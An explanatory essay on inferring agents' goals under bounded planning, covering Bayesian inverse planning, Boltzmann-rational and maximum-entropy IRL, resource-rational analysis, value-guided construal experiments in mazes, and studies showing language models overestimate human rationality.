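# Inferring the goals of agents who plan with limited resources

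## What does it mean to treat another agent as making the best use of limited thinking?

Goal inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. A person or learning algorithm doing this needs a model of how agents turn wants into actions. The usual model assumes that the agent picks the best available action apart from occasional slips, but real people plan with limited time, attention and memory. Resource-rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science, keeps the assumption that people choose well but extends it to how they think. It models them as making the best use of their limited time, attention and memory.

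Suppose a woman walks to a café the long way round a wall. A gap in the wall would have cut the walk to a third, but although she has seen the gap before, she never worked out that it leads through. A man who knows the short cut watches her pass it. If he assumes she planned her route as well as he could have, he might wrongly conclude that she is going somewhere else or wants the exercise. The café remains a possible destination if he allows that she may not have thought of the gap, but he then has to estimate how likely a person is to miss a gap like that one.

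### The walk as a decision problem

Call the man the observer and the woman the demonstrator, since hers is the behaviour he has to interpret. To reason about her plan he needs a description of her problem, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent acts, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. A policy is a rule for acting: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. That highest value, V, satisfies Bellman's equation, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete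 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in essentially this form:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward for taking the best action now plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state.

We can put the walk on a five-by-five grid. The woman starts in the bottom left corner. The café is in the bottom right corner and a bank is in the top right. A wall fills the middle column except for the top square, where she can walk round it, and the bottom square, which is the gap. The state is the square she stands on, the actions are single steps north, south, east and west, and every step has a reward of −1 until she arrives. With no discounting (γ = 1), the value of a square is minus the number of steps left. If she wants the café, her starting square has a value of −4, because the route through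 the gap takes four steps. A first step east is on that route, so its value is also −4. A first step north has a reward of −1 and leaves her five steps away, so its value is −6. Going round the top takes 12 steps. If she wants the bank, either route takes 8.

She goes round the top. Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals or beliefs by asking which of them would have led a planner to act as this agent did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the inference the form of Bayes' rule:

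$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The last term is what the observer believed before she set off. The term before it is the probability that a planner with that goal would move as she did, and the observer needs a model of planning to calculate it. If he assumes a perfect planner, he must rule out the café, because nobody who wanted it would go round the top. Baker and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, which lets the planner err. It takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so worse errors are rarer. With a middling amount of noise (each value multiplied by 0.5 before exponentiating), a café-goer choosing between the two routes makes the detour, which is eight steps longer than necessary, about 1.8% of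 the time. A bank-goer goes round the top half the time. If the observer began with even odds, he now gives the café a probability of about 3.5%.

People seem to reason in a similar way. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 participants watched small circles move through mazes and rated, at chosen moments, which of three marked objects each circle was heading for. Some mazes had a solid wall and others had a wall with a hole. When a circle went round a wall with a hole, participants rated an object it could have reached faster through the hole as a less likely goal than they did when the wall was solid. They presumably thought the circle would have gone through the hole if it had wanted that object. But the researchers assumed that the circle, like the participants, knew the whole maze. Their simplest model can explain an indirect path only as noise, and their two richer models add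 a change of goal or a stop along the way. None of the three includes a circle that wanted the object throughout but failed to plan the short cut.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine-learning relative of inverse planning, estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), IRL looks for a reward under which the behaviour is approximately optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning treats the behaviour as the output of a planner, which may be boundedly rational, and infers the intent behind it. In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, developers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and reported a 16–24% improvement in the quality of the recommended routes. Banerjee, Cornelisse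 and colleagues point out in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) that standard IRL assumes people act optimally apart from noise. It can therefore infer that a traveller dislikes a road they never considered.

### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

In the classical theory of rational choice, a person weighs the utility of each outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational strategy has to suit the mind's limits as well as the environment, and he proposed satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of somebody who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least five dollars. If the second gamble's payoffs all lie between $5.50 and $9.75, she can take it without looking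 at the remaining five.

From the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented the systematic errors that such shortcuts produce, and the list of errors grew long. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a tradeoff between generality and accuracy. Expected utility theory predicts what people will do in any new situation, but it is often wrong. A list of biases fits the situations in which psychologists found them, but leaves it unclear which heuristic people will use in a new one.

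John Anderson's rational analysis, from 1990, returned to optimality as a way to predict behaviour. The analyst specifies a cognitive system's goals and the environment it has adapted to, makes only minimal assumptions about its computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour and checks it against the data. Those minimal assumptions proved insufficient. Davis notes in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that exact solutions are out of reach for most of the problems people supposedly solve; in causal inference, for instance, the number of structures to compare grows exponentially with the number of variables.

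Researchers in artificial intelligence, including Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, asked what the best program would be for a given machine. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine could run would do better. Resource-rational analysis applies this standard with the human brain as the machine.

### The definition and the method

Lieder and Griffiths define the best mental procedure, or heuristic, for a brain B in an environment E as

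$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid h, s_0, B, E\big]$$

Here H_B is the set of procedures that the brain can run, and s₀ is what the person observes and already believes at the start. The first expectation measures how good the resulting decision or judgement is on average. The formula then subtracts the expected cost of running the procedure, which uses cognitive resources ρ for a time t_h. λ is the value lost by using one unit of resource for one unit of time, which depends on what else the person could have done with it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes the change from rational analysis as including the cost of cognition in the agent's utility function. It adds that work on AI safety has adopted the idea because AI systems must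 be aligned with people, whose cognitive abilities are limited.

The formula ranks procedures, and even the best available procedure can produce a poor action on a particular day. Following the main street may work well for the woman over a year of errands but lead her to a poor choice on the way to the café. She also doesn't have to solve the equation in her head, which would itself take a lot of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have found good procedures for most of the decisions people face. They also give a weaker standard for people who know only part of what their environment is like. Under this standard, the best procedure is the one that does best on average over the environments consistent with what the person knows. They expect people's heuristics to fall somewhat short of even this standard, because adaptation is also limited.

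When an agent thinks in steps, finding the best procedure for thinking becomes a Markov decision process. Ho and Griffiths explain that each computation counts as a mental action, and that the sequence ends when the agent decides it has done enough and acts. In one of their examples, a person chooses between three snacks while an eye tracker records where they look. The model treats each moment of looking at a snack as one noisy sample of how much the person likes it. The best policy is to sample the higher-value snacks more, since those matter most to the final choice, and people do look longer at the snacks they like more.

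The method has five steps, as Lieder and Griffiths lay it out:

1. State the problem that the mind has to solve, and its ideal solution.
2. Posit the class of algorithms that the mind might use, what their computations cost, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Find the algorithm in that class that best trades accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where they disagree, revise the account of the problem or of the mind's limits and go round again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

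For the woman at the wall, the problem is to reach her destination by a short route. The available computations might be recalling the usual street, which takes little effort, and tracing where each opening in the wall leads, which takes more. The third step is then to work out on which errands tracing is worth the extra effort. The result depends on how much effort the analyst assigned to each computation in the second step, and critics of the approach most distrust the analyst's freedom to revise those values afterwards.

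Davis has a different complaint. Modellers tend to fix how the agent represents a problem and optimise only the algorithm that runs on that representation. An agent with limited resources may also have some choice over the representation, and which algorithm is efficient depends on that choice. The woman's failure could come from either the algorithm or the representation. She may have had the gap in mind and stopped thinking before she traced it, or she may have pictured the wall as solid from the start.

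### Having limits and allocating them well

The man at the window could assume that the woman plans optimally, with or without random error. He could instead assume that she has a structured limit, a definite restriction that affects her behaviour in a regular way, such as looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Or he could assume that she also allocates her limited resources well, thinking harder where it helps and leaving out what does not matter. Resource-rational models make this last assumption, which is much stronger than assuming only that she has limits.

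*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) works with structured limits alone. Its simulated agents perform a task called Mouselab, in which a player uncovers rewards of −4, −2, 2 or 4 hidden at the nodes of a tree, losing one point per click, and then picks a path from the root to a leaf. Each agent looks one, two or three steps ahead. It remembers only the last few values it uncovered and plans as though it had never seen the earlier ones. From the agents' behaviour, the researchers use Bayes' rule to compute how probable each depth of lookahead and each memory size is. The calculation would be the same even if looking two steps ahead were a poor choice for that tree. Showing that an agent had chosen its depth well would require a penalty for looking further, and evidence that the agent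 adjusts its depth when the penalty or the stakes change.

Evidence that an agent's thinking is limited does not show that the agent uses it well, and sometimes the data support only the first claim. In a common perception experiment, people judge whether more dots are moving to the left or to the right. Psychologists usually model the judgement as a running total of noisy evidence that triggers a decision when it crosses a threshold, and they can calculate which threshold yields the most reward per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than that threshold requires before deciding. This finding is compatible with the model of a running total and a threshold, but it counts against the claim that people set the threshold optimally, at least if they are trying to maximize reward per second. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is "too early to know how resource-rational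 people really are", and offer the framework as a tool for building models.

The difference matters in practice because each assumption about how the woman plans leads an observer to interpret her detour on the grid differently. The table starts with even odds between the café and the bank, and every row except the first uses the same noise as before.

| What the observer assumes about her | Chance of the detour if she wants the café | Chance of the same route if she wants the bank | Probability of the café after he sees it |
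|---|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Plans perfectly, with random error | 1.8% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Overlooks the gap half the time, whatever her errand | 51% | 75% | 40% |
| Looks for gaps when it pays; looking costs as much as 3 steps | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Looks for gaps when it pays; looking costs as much as 10 steps | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last two rows assume that she has learned from experience on which errands a short cut is likely to help. The gap saves eight steps on the way to the café and none on the way to the bank, so she wouldn't bother to look for it on the way to the bank. If looking takes as much effort as three steps, she would look on the way to the café and almost certainly go through, so the detour is even stronger evidence against the café than it was under random error. If looking takes as much effort as ten steps, she looks on neither errand, and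 the detour gives the observer no evidence about where she is going. An observer may have good evidence that people miss gaps, and then assume that they miss them only when it doesn't matter. In the three-step case, that untested assumption lowers his probability for the café from 40% to under 2%.

### Running the model backwards

Each row of the table rests on a forward model, which starts from a goal and a set of limits and produces behaviour. The observer needs the inverse. He has the behaviour and wants the goal, and if he is unsure of the limits he has to infer them as well:

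$$P(\text{goal}, \text{limits} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{limits})\; P(\text{goal}, \text{limits})$$

He may not know several things about her limits. One is the construal, the simplified version of the task in which she plans, with some details left out. Another is her planning depth, the number of steps she works out explicitly before she moves. A third is her cost of deliberation, the time or effort that further thinking takes, which separates the last two rows of the table. If he is wrong about any of these, he may misjudge what she wants. In Banerjee and colleagues' toy driving world, the car loses no points for touching ice, but ice makes it slip sideways with probability 0.4, and it loses 100 points if it hits a parked car. A simulated driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice drives straight over it next to the parked cars. An observer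 who assumed that this driver had taken the ice into account could easily conclude that it did not much mind a collision.

Researchers keep the inference manageable by treating some of these quantities as known. Baker and colleagues fix the form of the planner and infer the goal. Banerjee and colleagues fix the rewards and infer what the driver tends to ignore. Dubey and colleagues infer lookahead and memory in a task whose payoffs they set themselves. The man at the window doesn't know any of these quantities in advance, so he can't tell from a single detour whether the woman is going to the bank or is going to the café and finds it too much trouble to look for gaps in walls.

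## Why not assume optimal planning, or optimal planning with random errors?

An observer can avoid estimating a demonstrator's limits by assuming that she plans perfectly, or that she plans perfectly and then slips at random. Random slips became the standard assumption in inverse planning and IRL for good reasons, but it leads to predictable errors when some good options are harder to find than others.

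### Two likelihoods

Each assumption gives the observer a likelihood, the probability of an action given the goal, to put into Bayes' rule. If the demonstrator is optimal and breaks ties evenly, the likelihood is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \begin{cases} 1/|A^{*}(s)| & \text{if } a \in A^{*}(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where A*(s) is the set of actions with the highest value in state s under the reward function R. The Boltzmann-rational model uses

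$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how noisy the choice is. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows she approaches the optimal policy. The 0.5 that multiplied each value in the walk to the café was a β.

An observer who assumes optimal planning rules out the agent's true goal at her first mistake. Suppose the woman starts in her corner of the grid, takes one step north, then turns back and walks through the gap to the café. The step north rules out the café because it isn't on an optimal path there, and turning back rules out the bank for the same reason. If the observer instead allows for random errors, with a β of 0.5, the step north only lowers his probability for the café from 50% to 35%, and he can revise it as she goes on.

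The exponential form also has a mathematical justification, which Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, summarise. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed describing behaviour by its features, such as how much hill a route climbs, and looking for a policy with the same average features as the demonstrator's. Many policies match equally well. Brian Ziebart and colleagues settled the choice in 2008 by taking the matching policy with the highest entropy H, which is the most random one:

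$$\max_{\pi} H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f]$$

This policy has no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. It has the exponential form, and the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. Its values differ slightly from Q above because they also account for randomness in later steps. The policy is easy to fit because the gradient is the demonstrator's average features minus those of the current policy. The algorithm therefore raises the weight on any feature whose average is higher for the demonstrator than for the policy.

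The derivation supports the exponential form for an observer who knows only the averages. It isn't evidence that people err this way. An observer who also knows which tasks people find hard has information that the averages leave out.

### What the model assumes about errors

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds of choosing the better of two actions are exp(βd), where d is the difference in value between them. Errors therefore become rarer as the difference grows. If a person takes the better action three times in four when it is worth 4 points more, the model predicts that they will take it nine times in ten when it is worth 8 more, and 27 times in 28 when it is worth 12 more.

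The model also treats errors as independent from step to step. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who has three routes to work, of which B is the best, but takes route A four days in a row. If the observer already knows the rewards, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts route B on the fifth day with the same high probability as on the first, because it assumes that past actions carry no information about future ones once the current state is known.

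Finally, the difficulty of finding the better action doesn't affect the predicted chance of choosing it, because the formula includes only the values of the actions and not the work of computing them. This objection also motivates the research on latent inference budgets.

### An easy maze and a hard one

Suppose an agent in a maze can reach a goal worth 10 or a goal worth 6, and taking either path subtracts 4, which leaves net values of 6 and 2. In an easy maze, both paths are in plain view, and the agent takes the better goal 10 times out of 10. In a hard maze, the path to the better goal is just as short but lies among many dead ends, and the agent takes the better goal 5 times out of 10.

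An observer who fits a single β to both mazes has 15 good choices out of 20 to explain. The gap in value is 4 in every trial, so the best fit satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4\beta}} = 0.75, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 3}{4} \approx 0.275$$

The fitted model predicts 75% in each maze, which is 25 points too low in the easy one and 25 points too high in the hard one. If 75% were right for both, a result at least this lopsided (10 out of 10 in the easy maze and 5 or fewer in the hard one) would occur about 0.4% of the time. More trials would not fix the mismatch, because β would stay at 0.275 if the agent kept the same pattern.

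In IRL the reward can vary too, which makes the error harder to spot because the model can then fit the choices. Suppose the algorithm can assign a reward to the corridor that leads to the better goal in the hard maze. With β = 1, it predicts that the agent will choose the better goal 98% of the time in the easy maze. A corridor reward of −4 makes the two goals equally attractive in the hard maze, so it predicts 50% there. The observed choices are about 60 times as probable under this model as under the single β of 0.275. The observer concludes that the agent dislikes the corridor, when it often failed to find the way through. If the observer had watched only the hard maze and let the values of the goals vary, he would have concluded that the agent valued both goals equally.

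He could tell the explanations apart by marking the route through the hard maze. The table gives the chance that the agent takes the better goal under each explanation.

| Explanation | Easy maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with the route marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rationality parameter, 0.275 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Parameter of 1, and the agent dislikes the corridor | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Parameter of 1, and the agent misses the route about half the time | 98% | 50% | 98% |

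A robot that tried to help by acting on the false preference would steer the agent away from the corridor, even though the agent needed a signpost.

### The case for random error

An observer rarely knows what kind of mistake an agent is making, and a confident but wrong theory of the agent's mistakes can do more harm than no theory. Suppose the observer has heard that people fail in hard mazes, so he expects the agent to reach the better goal there only one time in ten. The flat 75% prediction ignores the maze's difficulty, yet it makes the agent's actual record of five in ten about 39 times as probable as his prediction does.

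A low β also makes the observer cautious in general. In the café example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 raises from 1.8% to 31% the chance that a café-goer makes the detour. After seeing the detour, he gives the café a probability of 38% instead of 3.5%. This is close to the 40% from the model in which the woman overlooks the gap half the time, though he doesn't model whether she notices it. But he learns less from informative behaviour. If she walks through the gap, his probability for the café rises to 58%, compared with 66% in the overlooking model.

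Models built on rewards also have a practical advantage over the main alternative, imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded human actions. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that imitation learning needs a lot of data from the specific environment and may not carry over to another. A model built on rewards often needs little data and tends to transfer more easily.

The observer is this cautious only when β is low. An observer who estimates β on tasks that people find easy and then applies that estimate to a hard task will be overconfident. Theorems on misspecification precisely describe the errors that such mismatches cause.

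One remedy is to let β vary between people. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, have a robot infer a person's reward weights together with a temperature, the inverse of β, representing the person's expertise. In simulation, error measures were on average two orders of magnitude smaller than when the robot worked from incorrect assumptions about the person's preferences and expertise. This is a good reason not to guess β in advance, but letting it vary between people doesn't help with the two mazes, because the same agent ran both.

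*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function of the state, β(s). This lets β vary with difficulty, so the model can fit both mazes with a high β in the easy one and a β of zero in the hard one. But at β = 0 the agent would choose at random even if the better goal were worth 1,000, whereas a person with that much to gain would presumably search for longer. The observer would also learn nothing about the agent's preferences from the hard maze.

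### Errors that repeat

Beliaev and Pedarsani go further with a method called IRLEED, which learns from several demonstrators of unknown quality. Each demonstrator i has a precision β_i and also a personal bias ε_i, which distorts the shared reward weights θ:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{\theta + \epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

The algorithm estimates all of these together and gives precise demonstrators more influence over the estimate of θ. The bias relaxes the assumption that errors are independent, since a person with a distorted view of the reward repeats the same mistake. Errors still shrink as the stakes grow, but this now depends on the stakes the demonstrator perceives.

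The main test used simulated demonstrators in a gridworld and varied their precision and bias across 121 settings, with five demonstrators per dataset, 40 trajectories from each and 100 random seeds per setting. IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from standard maximum-entropy IRL. In one dataset, the demonstrators visited a corner more often than its true reward warranted. Standard IRL overestimated the corner's reward, much as the observer of the hard maze wrongly inferred a dislike of the corridor, and IRLEED removed this bias.

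The method also did well on harder tasks. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, it learned from noisy and biased demonstrators and earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 times for the same algorithm without the expertise estimates. On two Atari games, it beat that algorithm by 17% when trained on simulated expert play combined with recordings of human play. Every method did poorly when trained on the human recordings alone. The researchers attributed this to differences in colour and sampling rate between the recordings and the simulator.

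IRLEED is not guaranteed to recover the true reward, because only the sum of θ and ε_i affects behaviour. An error that all the demonstrators share therefore looks the same as a shared preference. The gridworld simulation drew each bias at random around zero, so the errors could partly cancel, but they would not cancel if five people all missed the same hidden path.

Laidlaw and Dragan relax independence without changing the reward. Their Boltzmann policy distribution applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

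$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. The observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts. After seeing the person take route A for four days, the observer expects route A on the fifth. Policies with lower expected reward are still less probable, and the model still doesn't account for how hard it is to find a good policy.

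They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, in three kitchen layouts. The task was to predict each player's next action during an episode of about three minutes. The Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing in any layout. The policy distribution did nearly as well as an imitation model trained on other recordings of human play, although it used no human data beyond the episode itself. Part of the gap arose because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. With those removed, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted better but still did worse than the other two.

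Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward throughout and leave reward inference to future work. They argue that if the Boltzmann-rational model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody could use it to infer the correct reward. This claim seems too strong for an observer who only needs to rank the goals. The single β of 0.275 predicts the choices in both mazes badly, but an observer who pools the 20 choices will conclude that the agent prefers the better goal.

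### Language models as observers

Large language models increasingly interpret what people do, without being given an explicit likelihood. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o) predicted people's recorded choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble of higher expected value, whereas people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to human choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose instead.

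"Rational" here means maximising expected value, but a person who takes a sure $5 over a risky gamble worth slightly more on average may dislike risk. Some of the gap could therefore come from a preference the models leave out rather than from human error.

Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models compared 47 choices among bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with human participants' ranking, and both were close to that of a Bayesian observer who assumes noisy rational choice. People evidently make the same assumption about each other, so a model's interpretation of someone's behaviour can seem sensible to a human judge and still be wrong about the person.

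Results with newer models are similar. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports that GPT-5 struggled to match people's estimates of game outcomes when those estimates fell short of the game-theoretic optimum. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a number-guessing game in which models including ChatGPT and Claude lost because they overestimated how logically their human opponents would play.

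Research from 2026 has looked more at how models make their own choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models come closer to maximising expected utility when they reason before answering. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between standard and premium products, and found that reasoning did not reliably make them less sensitive to how the purchase was framed. Neither result settles whether current models share the assumption that Liu and colleagues found, because a model can choose rationally itself and still expect people to err.

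## Which parts of a task does a limited planner leave out?

An observer can't use a model of random error to predict which options a person will miss, but can instead model the task as the person pictures it. A woman who pictures the wall as solid will walk round it however carefully she plans, and her route is the best one in the task as she pictures it. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) proposed a theory of how people form these simplified versions of a task, or construals. The theory, called value-guided construal, is that people include a detail when it improves the plan enough to justify the effort of keeping it in mind.

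### Choosing a construal and planning in it

A chess player can save effort by looking only a few moves ahead, or by thinking about only the pieces that matter. Ho and colleagues let the planner choose both what to do and which parts of the task to represent, a choice they call a construal. This gives two nested optimisations. The inner one finds the best plan within a given construal. The outer one picks the construal whose plan will do best in the real task, after subtracting a penalty for the effort of holding that construal in mind.

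The planner can draw on N cause-and-effect relationships, φ₁ to φ_N, such as the fact that walking into a sofa stops you. A construal c is a subset of them, and the planner predicts what an action will do by multiplying together the ones she has included and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

$$P_c(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\prod_{\phi \in c} \phi(s,a,s')}{\sum_{z} \prod_{\phi \in c} \phi(s,a,z)}$$

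Here φ(s,a,s′) is how likely action a is to lead from state s to state s′ according to a relationship, and z runs over every possible next state.

In a maze, one relationship describes ordinary movement. An arrow key moves the player one square, except for a 1 in 100,000 chance that nothing happens. Each obstacle adds a relationship that rules out entering its squares. If the construal includes an obstacle, staying put is the only possible outcome when the player walks into it, so rescaling the probabilities makes that outcome certain. If the construal omits the obstacle, the planner expects to pass through it. The states, actions and rewards are the same in every construal.

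She computes her plan π_c with these simplified predictions but has to carry it out in the real task, where the transitions follow P. The value of the plan there is the construal's behavioural utility:

$$U(\pi_c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c,\,P}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} U(s_t)\Big]$$

U(s) is the reward in state s, and s_t is the state she reaches after t steps. The formula averages her total reward over the routes she might take when π_c picks her actions and P determines where they lead. Ho and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to pull a coffee table across a living room and leaves the sofa out of the construal. The plan works in the construal, but the person backs into the sofa when carrying it out.

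The value of representation subtracts a cost of one point for every relationship in the construal:

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

The planner then chooses among construals with some noise, which the temperature α controls:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\text{VOR}(c)/\alpha\big)$$

As α approaches zero, she always picks the best construal. The probability that she attends to a given obstacle is the total probability of the construals that contain it.

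### A maze with two obstacles

Suppose obstacle A stands on the direct route to the goal and obstacle B is off to the side. A planner who represents A steers round it from the start and arrives in 10 steps. If she leaves A out, she walks up to it before going round it, and takes 14 steps. B doesn't affect her route. She loses one point for each step and one for each obstacle she represents, and the temperature is 1.

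| Obstacles in the construal | Steps taken | Cost of representing | Value of representation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 1 | −11 | 69.6% |
| A and B | 10 | 2 | −12 | 25.6% |
| Neither | 14 | 0 | −14 | 3.5% |
| B only | 14 | 1 | −15 | 1.3% |

The rows add up to about a 95% chance that she attends to A and about a 27% chance that she attends to B. She sometimes attends to B only because her choice is noisy and the mistake loses her just one point. Ho and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 for the predictions they registered before their experiments. At that setting, she would attend to B less than 0.01% of the time and to A practically always.

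The rule for choosing a construal has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational model, but it predicts a different kind of error. In the 5% of cases where the planner leaves out A, she heads straight for it, because every step toward it is correct in her construal. Under a model of random slips, each of those steps would be a separate mistake.

Leaving out A can also be the right choice. If representing each obstacle subtracted five points, the value would be −15 for representing A alone and −14 for representing neither, and the chance that she attends to A would drop to 27%. Ignoring A would then be better because the four wasted steps would lose fewer points than representing it. According to value-guided construal, people leave out the details that would improve their plans too little to justify the effort of representing them. This is a stronger claim than that people leave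 details out because their resources are limited, so a test has to change how much each detail matters and check whether people's attention changes with it.

### What people notice in a maze

Ho and colleagues ran this test with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a black cross-shaped wall in the centre and several blue obstacles. The obstacles, start and goal changed from maze to maze. In the first experiment, 161 people used the arrow keys to move a circle through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle on an eight-point scale, later rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The theory predicted fairly well which of the 84 obstacles would have high awareness ratings and which would have low ones (effect size w = 0.52, large by convention). Awareness ratings were 0.13 higher on average for each one-standard-deviation increase in the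 predicted probability of attending to an obstacle.

People might remember an obstacle only because they walked past it. In the second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles vanished at the first step, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance. On half the trials, the researchers stopped them after two steps and asked for the ratings then. The relationship was almost as strong.

A third experiment used four mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but still affected which route to choose, for example because they blocked a tempting alternative. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to pick the one where it had been. The odds of a correct answer were nearly twice as high when the prediction for the obstacle was one standard deviation higher.

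Two control groups checked how much of this result arises without planning. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as an earlier participant had, but had to press a key when a red dot appeared. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's path. Value-guided construal still predicted the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for both groups. Its coefficient for recall accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58. For awareness ratings in the same mazes, it fell from 0.18 to 0.05, so those ratings seem to depend heavily on looking and moving as well as on planning.

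The researchers also tried to observe planning as it happened. They hid the obstacles and let participants reveal them one at a time with the mouse before moving. When the prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, the odds that people looked at it were roughly twice as high. This held for 167 people on the first set of mazes and for 179 on the mazes with distant but relevant obstacles.

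Perhaps people simply search through possible routes and remember whatever they meet on the way. To test this and similar explanations, Ho and colleagues compared their theory, value-guided construal, with ten other predictors. These included two standard search algorithms, the distance to bottlenecks in the maze, and the distance to the participant's path. They put all the predictors into one statistical model, removed them one by one, and measured the change in AIC, a score that rises as a model fits worse. On the first set of mazes, distance to the path mattered most. Removing it raised AIC by 1,080 in the first experiment, compared with 499 for value-guided construal. In the recall test on the other mazes, removing value-guided construal raised AIC by 112 for accuracy, and no other removal raised it by more than 6. Value-guided construal came first or second on every measure.

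This is good evidence that people attend to the obstacles that are relevant. A fixed limit, such as room in memory for three obstacles, wouldn't explain why people remember different kinds of obstacle as the maze changes. But Ho and colleagues also conclude that people balance complexity and usefulness optimally, and the evidence for that is weaker. Their model subtracts one point for each obstacle the planner represents, and they never varied this penalty. An agent that keeps walking into an obstacle it left out never reaches the goal and loses about 100 points, so the model would often select the same obstacles even if the penalty were 20 points.

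### Keeping an old construal

A planner may also revise her construal on the way. Ho and colleagues extend the theory to cover this by making the construal part of the state, so that she chooses a new construal c′ at each point:

$$V(s,c) = U(s) + \max_{c'}\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,c')\,V(s',c') - |c' - c|\Big]$$

The last term counts only the details she adds, so keeping or dropping a detail adds nothing to it. She therefore gives more attention to an obstacle that matters for most of the journey than to one that matters for two squares.

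Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, add a penalty for switching from one representation to another to explain functional fixedness, the failure to see an unfamiliar use for a familiar object. In Karl Duncker's demonstration from the 1940s, people receive a candle, matches and a box of tacks and have to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf, but many people see the box only as a container. As Ho points out in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, these people don't lack effort or knowledge. They try other ideas, such as melting the candle onto the wall, and they accept the solution as soon as they hear it.

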